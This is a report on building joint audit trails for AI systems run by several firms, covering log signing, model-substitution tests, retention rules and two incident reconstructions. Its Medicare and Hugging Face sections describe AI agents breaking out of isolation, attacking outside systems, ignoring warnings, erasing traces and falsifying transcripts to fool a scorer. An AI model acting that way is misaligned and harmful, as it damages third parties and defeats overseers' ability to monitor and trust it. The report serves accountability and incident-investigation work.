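The first three results come from simulations. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using much the same definition of responsibility as their method, so a low error shows that the program applies the definition well. It doesn't show that a court would divide the blame the same way.

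The last row is probably the best guide to the current claims assistant, because neither the insurer nor an outside auditor can rerun the provider's model exactly. The method can use repeated approximate reruns instead, but it then gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof. Unrecorded influence is another problem. When Du and Chen left 31 per cent of the coordination between components unrecorded, 15.7 per cent of the responsibility became invisible, although the method still assigned no blame wrongly.

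### Proving something without handing over the log

The firms can exchange evidence without showing each other everything. One way is to share signed references to log entries, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* calls signed pointers. For the carpet claim, the provider's pointer might include the prompt's hash and the replica's identity hash. An auditor could later request that one entry and check it against the pointer.

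If the provider can't produce the entry that a pointer refers to, the auditor has only a signed claim that the entry existed. A pointer that includes a hash of the entry is safer, because the provider can't later write a different entry that matches it.

The same paper suggests a ledger run by a neutral party, which collects entries from several organisations and preserves who wrote each one. Everyone can compare log heads there, but readers must still check that the ledger's operator shows them all the same version. Sorokin first built his prototype on Hyperledger, a ledger that several parties maintain together. He found that it handled at most 1,000 transactions a second and replaced it with a faster central log. That limit would hardly affect the claims assistant, since ten events for each of 10,000 claims a day average little more than one a second.

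Attested hardware lets a provider prove which software a machine is running without handing over the weights. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate processor that monitors an AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. They argue that for evidence about past work, it is enough if the provider can't secretly tamper with many devices. They think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

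If chip makers built the feature into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier AI development. Adding the feature to existing chips would be faster, but it would be easier to bypass. A software version could run on today's trusted execution environments. The insurer would also need evidence that its request reached an attested machine, because the provider could attest one replica and send the carpet claim to another. The protected environment could provide that evidence by signing the reply.

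Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to commit to the contents of memory without revealing them:

1. At random moments, the hardware copies the replica's memory, hashes the copy and stores the hash securely.
2. The provider keeps the full copies, or enough data to rebuild them.
3. At an audit, the provider produces the copies, along with the code and inputs that explain how the memory changed from one to the next.
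4. The auditor checks the copies against the stored hashes and looks for work that the explanation leaves out.

This reveals nothing until an audit, but the audit exposes a great deal and takes skilled engineers a long time. The provider could reduce the exposure by opening the copies only after an incident, or after a delay that makes its trade secrets less valuable.

The method is much better at detecting repeated behaviour than a single event. If a provider ran the wrong model 5 per cent of the time, 60 random snapshots would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. But if the replica spent two seconds on the carpet claim and the hardware took 24 random snapshots a day, the chance of a snapshot falling within those two seconds would be about 1 in 1,800.

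### Testing for an undisclosed change of model

An outsider can send requests and examine the replies without the provider's cooperation. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a different model. The auditor needs the weights of the promised model and uses them to measure how unlikely each reply is under that model. If all the replies are slightly unlikely, the provider may be using a different temperature or a hidden system prompt, so the test adjusts for such shifts across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely. A high count suggests that another model wrote them.

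An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 US cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. In tests on 26 services that appeared to run the promised model, the highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9 per cent per audit. At that rate, an insurer that ran the audit every week would get three or four false alarms a year.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends heavily on what it runs in place of the promised model. The following figures are for 200 ordinary requests to a service that promises Qwen3.8-27B.

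| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same generation | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute model, so the way a host runs a model can determine whether the test detects the substitution. In the last case, the test still detected nothing at a 10 per cent substitution rate after the number of requests was doubled to 400. The researchers created all these mixtures themselves by combining replies from known models, and did not catch a provider substituting one.

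*AgentProv* (2026) compares the tool calls a model chooses in prepared situations, because a provider's hidden system prompt can cause text-based tests to flag an honest provider. This approach is relevant to the claims assistant, whose most consequential output is a tool call. The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs in its evaluation. But that figure measures only how often the test detects a different model, so the insurer would still have to find out how often it flags an honest provider.

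*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses relays, which resell access to other firms' models. Its test is meant to tell whether a relay uses a substitute model for all requests or only some, and to estimate what share of requests get it.

Like the numerical checks that use a model's weights and seed, these tests assess batches of replies, not single claims. A provider could also recognise the test requests, answer them with the promised model, and keep using the substitute for everyone else, so the insurer should make them look like ordinary claims.

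### What the firms still can't prove

A snapshot of the whole assistant requires every firm to take part, and nobody can order them to. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that each administrator can observe and control only the machines in their own domain. The firms may also be competitors with reasons not to share information. The insurer can take a snapshot of its gateway, harness and index, and use signed receipts to select matching positions in the other logs. It can't reconstruct the prefix cache this way, because the cache's contents never appear in a receipt.

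Two firms that collude can omit the same exchange from both logs. If the insurer and the payment firm agree to remove a payment order, neither log has an unmatched message, and each firm can destroy the signature it received from the other. The method of Haeberlen and colleagues can detect such misconduct only if its effects reach an honest participant. The policyholder's bank might provide that evidence, since it received the money. If the firms exchanged only information and nothing else changed, there may be no evidence.

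When a firm stops answering, nobody else can fill the gap in the record. Other parties may be unable to tell a deliberate refusal from a broken connection, so Haeberlen and colleagues treat silence as grounds for suspicion, not proof. The insurer can show that it sent the order and received no receipt, but not whether the payment firm got the order, unless a payment or a later message reveals it.

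Some evidence is too sensitive to copy. Weights are trade secrets, and prompts contain details of customers' homes and health. Without access to both, an auditor can't replay the model's work or check whether the retrieved clause applied to the carpet. Sorokin notes that confidential data can make it impossible to complete the chain of evidence for an event. An auditor could work inside the provider's premises and report only the result, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

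An outside auditor can observe only what enters or leaves a firm's systems. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), such auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control sampling or internal logging. They can measure the provider's replies, but different internal events may produce the same reply.

### Who can keep the trail coherent

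Somebody has to combine the receipts, pointers and log heads into one trail. An obvious choice is whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that selects which component to call next. In the claims assistant, that layer is the insurer's harness. It takes part in every model call and payment order, so it is best placed to pass on identifiers, number the payments and detect a missing receipt.

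The insurer can't observe enough to vouch for the rest. It receives the model's name from the provider and can't see which weights a replica loaded, whether another customer's request changed the cache, or what the payment server did between receiving the order and confirming it. If the payment firm passes the order to its own agent, which consults a fraud-checking service, the harness records only one call. When agents from different firms call one another directly, there may be no common orchestration layer.

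The insurer also has an interest in the result, because the missing approval may be its own fault. Even an honest operator may lose evidence, as happened in the second-writer experiments when a harness discarded replies without recording them. The insurer could reasonably be responsible for linking the entries and listing the gaps, and each of the other firms for signing its receipts and producing its own entries. A party outside all three should hold the log heads and compare them.

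This division works only if the firms agree to it in advance. If the payment firm won't sign receipts, the insurer can record the refusal, but its record of the payment will end with the order it sent. The insurer should find out whether the payment firm will sign before the assistant makes its first payment, while it can still choose another firm.

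## How long each party keeps its records and who may see them

A signed receipt for the carpet claim is of little use once the payment firm has deleted the log entry it refers to. Each firm deletes records on its own schedule, and a policyholder may complain long after the first records are deleted. Suppose she complains 45 days after the payment, and the firms keep their records for the following periods.

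| Record | Kept for | Still there after 45 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server log | 10 years | Yes |
| Harness log | 2 years | Yes |
| Old versions of the document index | 1 year | Yes |
| Gateway log | 90 days | Yes |
| Provider's request log, prompts and replies | 30 days | No |
| Prefix cache | 24 hours at most | No |

The joint record is complete only for as long as its shortest-lived part. Excluding the cache, that is 30 days here, even though the payment firm keeps its log for ten years. A question can be answered only while all the records it needs still exist. On day 45, the insurer can still establish what the assistant ordered, but not which replica answered, unless the harness copied the replica's identity hash into its own log when the reply arrived.

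Unequal retention periods can also make an accurate record look false. After three years, the payment server's log still contains the order for 400 euros, but the harness log no longer contains the entry for sending it. An inconsistent cut or an intruder would leave the same mismatch. Each firm should therefore log the range of entries it deletes and the rule that applied. It should also keep the hash of the last deleted entry so that an auditor can check the first remaining link of the chain.

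### What model providers keep

Three large providers published these terms for their programming interfaces in 2026.

| Provider | Prompts and replies by default | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Needs approval; some features still store data |
| Anthropic | Deleted within 30 days; kept at least 30 days for its most capable models | By arrangement; generally not for those models |
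| Google (Gemini) | 55 days | Needs approval for each project; answers based on Google Search or Maps are still stored for 30 days |

A retention period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a customer can't count on records still being there on day 29. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. Both can be true, since a company that deletes a prompt immediately has also deleted it within 30 days.

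The retention period also depends on which feature the harness uses. If it uses the Conversations interface, OpenAI stores a conversation until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may store a reply produced in the background for only about ten minutes, and its prompt caches last no more than 24 hours. Data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's rules. A programmer at the insurer could shorten the joint record by switching to another interface, without changing the model or any contract.

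Providers keep most of these logs to detect misuse, so the insurer may not be able to get its own entries back. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* terms, only authorised employees may review the content, and they do so when Google's systems have flagged something. Google also offers customers a separate log, which its *Data logging and sharing* document describes as private to the customer's project. The project owner can switch this log off.

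Anthropic may keep flagged content longer, for up to two years, and its classifiers' scores for up to seven years. A harmless, unflagged claim could be deleted within a month while a suspicious one remains, so an investigator comparing the two may not have a fair sample.

### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after it has answered. An insurer may want this to protect its customers' privacy, but it then can't check its own ledger against the provider's stored copies, as Dai and colleagues did. The insurer would also hold the only full text of the carpet claim.

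A signed pointer with hashes of the prompt and reply would still allow part of that check. A regulator could later check the insurer's copy against the hashes, even if the provider had kept none of the customer's letter.

Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Under the terms in *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, Google removes the content and identifying details, such as IP addresses, before it writes the log entry, so the entry can't be used to link a request to a claim. Customers who base answers on Google Search can't switch off the 30-day storage. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that zero retention may not be possible with some advanced features.

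The retention period also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models that require at least 30 days of retention, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Claude Fable 5.2 joined the list on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for internal business applications, and Anthropic is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

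OpenAI has a similar plan. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on content that stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines under keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. This protects the policyholder's privacy, but it puts the evidence under the control of the customer, here the insurer, whose conduct a regulator may want to examine. The insurer could delete the text or destroy the keys.

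### The Medicare portal

Records have to last until someone looks for them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, and the rows in italics show when a record of the break-in would have expired under different retention periods.

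| Date in 2026 | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 | Agent gets into the portal |
| *19 July* | *30* | *A 30-day record expires* |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date |
| *13 August* | *55* | *A 55-day record expires* |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 18 September | 91 | Agency's staff are still reviewing logs |
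| *19 December* | *183* | *A six-month record expires* |

Earlier accounts, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, date the access to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days. That count probably mixes an American date with an Australian one, because it was still 18 June in California at the time. By the Australian dates, a record kept for 30 days would have disappeared 53 days before the notice, or 54 days by the dates in the earlier accounts.

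The incident is only an illustration, because the agent was internal and the retention terms for OpenAI's customers did not govern its records. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it could review those runs only because it had kept records of them.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the agency had not detected the break-in on its own, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. On 18 September the agency's staff were still checking whether the agent had done anything else. They could tell from their logs only if the logs went back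 91 days and recorded the relevant events.

OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the agency's security team didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. If the relevant logs had been due for deletion after 85 days, the agency would have lost them before it confirmed the vulnerability.

### Logs that firms never keep

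A retention period covers only the logs a firm collects. Dynatrace, a vendor of monitoring software, surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports that half of the companies drop or never collect an average of 86 per cent of their logs. Two thirds of the companies said the cost of managing logs had outgrown their value.

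Dynatrace benefits if companies worry about their logging, so its figures need independent confirmation. They also measure only the volume of logs discarded. A firm could discard 86 per cent of its log lines and lose mostly debugging messages, or discard 1 per cent and lose every approval. The finding about who decides what to discard is more useful to the insurer. The teams that cut logs are usually responsible for spending, while the people who need the logs after an incident work in other parts of the company.

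Firms may also be wrong about which records they have. Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue, a security company that responds to incidents, describes clients who spent three days looking for logs they had never stored. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she says that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. She draws on cases in which staff used AI tools without permission, but doesn't say how many. Such firewall records would show whether the claims assistant had contacted a service missing from its harness log.

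### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, so most firms have to decide for themselves which fields to record.

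| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Provider of the high-risk system | Keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider of the high-risk system | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply |
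| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months |

Six months is the minimum retention period for logs, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change it. The duties to keep logs and to give an authority access to them apply only "to the extent such logs are under" the control of the party concerned.

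That phrase matters a great deal when a system has several owners. The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but not household claims. If the insurer adapted it to price health insurance, the insurer would be both provider and deployer under the Act, because it would have built the system and put it to use under its own name. The model provider would be its supplier.

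The insurer would have to keep the logs of its gateway, harness and index for six months. On a plain reading, this duty wouldn't cover the replica's log, which the insurer doesn't control. Article 19 wouldn't require the model provider to keep its logs for six months either, because it isn't the provider of the high-risk system. The replica's log could therefore have been deleted five months before a regulator looks for it, even though everyone had complied.

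The parties can best close that gap in their agreement under Article 25(4), though the Act doesn't prescribe a retention period for it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a similar case. They point out that a firm that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model bears final responsibility, but depends on the model's supplier for the technical information it needs to show compliance.

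The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Technical standards could eventually supply the missing fields. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. Proposals for agent audit records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, have less standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates it. A contract that refers to a draft should therefore name the exact version and attach a copy.

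### Keeping and deleting

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, bars firms from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions, including for data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim, but the insurer can't use them to keep every letter forever in case someone sues. It can set separate periods, for example a long one for amounts, approvals and hashes and a shorter one for letters and prompts, and record the reason for each.

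A court can override the schedule. In May 2025, in the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected many people who had no part in the dispute, including users who had deleted their chats. In October 2025 the judge ended the general duty, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

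OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements for its API. A preservation order can only stop deletion, so it can't recover text that a provider never stored.

Destroying encryption keys can reconcile some of these demands. For the claims assistant, it would work like this:

1. The harness creates a separate random key for each claim and encrypts the letter and prompts with it.
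2. It includes the hash of the encrypted text in the log's hash chain.
3. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the key and logs the destruction.

The chain still passes its check because the encrypted text hasn't changed, but nobody can read the letter. The erasure fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, or if a copy of the letter survives in an employee's export or the provider's logs. Lawyers may disagree about whether unreadable data counts as erased. The amount and the approval should stay unencrypted, for the same reason that the insurer shouldn't store them only as hashes.

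Deleting a key takes an instant and can't be undone. If a court order or an auditor's request arrives, the insurer has to suspend the deletion of keys as well as files.

### Terms to settle before the first claim

A deployer has the most influence over these periods before it signs. The figures here are examples for the claims assistant.

| Term | What the firms should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
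| Fields | What each firm logs for every request, and which fields it signs | Request and order numbers, identity hash, hashes of prompt and reply, sampling settings |
| Period | A minimum for each kind of record, counted from the event | 13 months for the fields above |
| Clock accuracy | Largest error against official time, time zone, logging of clock resets | 10 milliseconds, in UTC |
| Preservation on notice | Whom to notify, what to keep, how fast, and when the duty ends | Deletion stops within 24 hours |
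| Auditor access | Who may look, at which fields, where, and who pays | An outside auditor reads the entries within ten working days |

The retention period should cover the longest likely delay before a complaint, plus the time it takes to react. If customers have a year to complain, the insurer needs up to two weeks to assess a complaint, and the provider needs a day to stop deletion, records should be kept for 365 + 14 + 1 = 380 days, or about 13 months. Short entries take up little storage. With 10,000 claims a day, five model calls per claim and 500 bytes per call, 380 days of records take up 9.5 gigabytes.

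The clock term determines which disputes the timestamps can settle. If each firm's clock can be off by up to 10 milliseconds, the order of two events recorded by different firms is uncertain when their timestamps are within 20 milliseconds of each other. The contract should also give the insurer the timestamps it needs to make its own estimate of the offset between the clocks.

A preservation notice should give the request numbers if the insurer has them, and otherwise a time range wide enough to allow for clock error. The provider then suspends deletion, counts the matching entries and returns a signed hash of them, so that both firms can later agree on what the provider saved. A notice will nearly always arrive too late to preserve the prefix cache, so the log of every request must include anything the insurer needs to know about cached tokens.

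The provider and the insurer should each have to notify the other. For example, if the provider discovers that a replica served the wrong version in June, it should preserve the affected entries before it finishes its review, and notify the insurer at an address that somebody monitors.

The contract should cover auditor access in the most detail, because a general right to "audit" may only cover reading the provider's certificates. It should name the log fields and say whether the auditor may take copies. The auditor's access should last as long as the old records exist, even after the insurer changes provider. Access lets someone outside the insurer compare the entries, although there are still technical limits on what one firm can establish about another's machines.

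The insurer can then test the terms. Infosecurity Magazine recommends taking one consequential action from the previous week and trying to explain it using only existing records. A harder test is to stage a claim, wait until just before the shortest agreed retention period ends, and ask every firm for its entries.

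## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from several parties' records

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to reconstruct an intrusion from records that nobody had designed to be combined. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them began messaging each other through an internal server. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they got into its production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories.

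### Who held which records

| Record | Held by | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | What each agent did, and why |
| Infrastructure logs and security alerts | OpenAI | New accounts, unusual traffic, stolen credentials |
| Storage of the server that failed on 4 July | OpenAI, which preserved it on 5 July | What the agents did before the intrusion |
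| Contents of the agents' message board | OpenAI, which copied them on 20 July | What the agents told one another |
| Forensic evidence from its own systems | Hugging Face | What the intruders reached and took |
| Shortened links and files in public repositories | Anyone who found them | What the agents tried to do on outside services |

The transcripts contain the agents' commands and the replies they received, but only Hugging Face could check what its servers had done in between. The volume of logs was also a problem, and SC Media reports that OpenAI used AI to help search more than 7 billion of them.

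### How the firms connected their accounts

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym.

Three matches linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had preserved files from an outside storage account where the agents kept material, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its response. It also reported that it had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal server during its investigation.

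A matching credential alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The matching account and server name made a coincidence much less likely. Together, the three matches served as the shared identifier that a trace would normally provide.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had been involved. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, according to *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer.

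### Three visits to the same evidence

OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

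| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A test showed that most of the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly all agents that had used the board |

For the test, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of this activity.

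OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it instead supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. METR repeated the test and traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact action and another six to an agent, but found no author for the remaining one. (METR's itemised results add up to 101, so one case is probably counted twice.) METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

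That figure can't be extended to everything the agents did. The test starts from messages on the board, and the rule for choosing transcripts also depended on the board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, it would be missing from both the messages and the chosen transcripts, and the test would not reveal the gap.

### Putting times back into the transcripts

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. So the investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a website's reply, and spaced the other actions evenly between those points.

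Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with four actions in between. The method places them at 14:02, 14:04, 14:06 and 14:08. If the first action was slow and finished at 14:08, its estimated time is six minutes too early.

The investigators measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The test favours the method because known times tend to cluster. Errors were much larger where known times were sparse, and the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. These errors vary from one action to the next, whereas a clock offset affects all of a component's entries in much the same way.

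The two published accounts provide another check. All times are in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI's timeline | METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start the main message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 |
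| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 |

In the last three rows, the two accounts agree to within minutes, but they aren't fully independent because METR relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details. In the first row they differ by seven hours, probably because they date different events. METR describes an agent that made test entries on the server and posted its first message to other agents about seven hours later. OpenAI seems to count the first entry as the start of the board. OpenAI also gives the number of credentials as 14, while METR gives it as two.

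### Missing activity and a sudden stop

METR estimates that even the final set of transcripts covers a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some transcripts end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the senders' transcripts stopped. Other activity was lost when the agents' machines reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agents' memory of that period. In one transcript, the agent finds messages that it had sent but no longer remembered.

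The board's contents were also incomplete, since agents communicated elsewhere on the same server and on outside services. According to METR, OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages on that server. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

The largest unexplained event came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the investigators' software had classed as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but the investigators didn't examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm it.

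OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the stop. A staff member may have ended the runs, a machine may have failed, or a time limit may have expired. The stop may have interrupted the attack before Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. An end marker with a reason would probably have shown why the runs stopped.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had made some transcripts show false results for their commands, with clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. An earlier search for deception had missed this entirely. The agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

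Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. METR argues that agents would have needed much more progress to hide a falsification completely, and that some half-successful attempts should then have been visible. This argument is reasonable, but the search had limited power, since it missed at least one falsified transcript that the investigators already knew about.

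OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the attempts its staff observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This appears to contradict METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both can be true if graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to edit entries after they were written. METR also found no sign that such attempts succeeded. The published reports don't show which explanation is right, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

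The copy of the message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control over the server to delete or edit messages. METR considers it unlikely that they materially altered the board, since it saw only failed attempts and little reason for them to try. Daily anchors would have allowed a direct check for changes.

### A suspect as the reader

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The rest had run on an internal research model, which OpenAI had restricted access to. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them.

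They did catch some errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. When an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying but says it can't rule it out.

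These problems matter most for claims about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, and HiddenLayer, which studied material the agents had left on Hugging Face, agrees. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks had no solution. METR has better evidence because it could compare the agents' reasoning with their messages, but its investigators read much of that evidence in summaries by an unreliable reader.

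### Scope and access

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators say its limits also excluded the agents' use of message boards since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, attacks on other targets, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They could ask for datasets but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

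OpenAI explained the dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. It initially declined a request for broader data because collecting them would take substantial time, but later supplied most of what the investigators needed. These reasons make sense for a study of one intrusion but are less convincing for a study of how the agents came to cooperate, because OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May.

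Within the agreed dates, the records from before 7 July are also sparse. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new server, which erased the messages on the old board. The investigators saw one transcript from before then and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI attested that the investigators had missed no critical steps. Somebody might be able to check that statement using the storage OpenAI preserved on 5 July, which the investigators did not use.

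OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The private version contained over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. It also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its judgement calls while it negotiated the text, though it stands by the findings.

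### Traces in public places

Outside investigators without OpenAI's permission could use only what the agents had left in public. A post titled *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* describes a public repository that had automatically captured some of the agents' malicious files, providing a second record of their activity even though nobody had set it up to monitor them. The investigators also found exposed keys and worked with Hugging Face to have them removed from public repositories. They caution that their conclusions about the agents' motives and about which agent did what are less well supported than their other findings.

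A much larger collection followed on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which has eight authors, three of them from the startup Parse. They studied nearly a million shortened links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. Parse's engineers had started looking because they wrongly suspected that the agents had used Parse's service.

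The links contain fragments of the agents' work on outside services. Swarm traces reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work, and searched the company's internal Slack messages. The authors also published a redacted dataset, so other people can check the paper's interpretation, which isn't possible with OpenAI's transcripts.

A link is better evidence that someone attempted an action than that the action succeeded. DT Next says it is unclear whether the agents managed to search and download the Slack messages. OpenAI's timeline records that on 11 and 12 July agents confirmed that stolen credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform worked, so they had access, but only Hugging Face's or Slack's own logs could show which messages they read.

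OpenAI said it had not yet reviewed the study, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. It expected to need months to verify all the cases and notify the other organisations affected. Some of those organisations may have lost evidence by then. For example, a service that keeps its logs for 90 days would have deleted its entries for 9 July by 7 October.

### What the gaps cost

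| Step | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence before cleaning up | OpenAI saved the outside account's files before removing them | None here, since these files led to the connection with Hugging Face |
| Share identifiers across firms | The firms matched credentials, an account and a server name afterwards | Four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the connection |
| Collect complete transcripts | OpenAI first supplied a selection | Two more visits, and 25 days from the first draft to publication |
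| Record the time of each action | The transcripts lacked these times | The order of closely spaced actions is uncertain |
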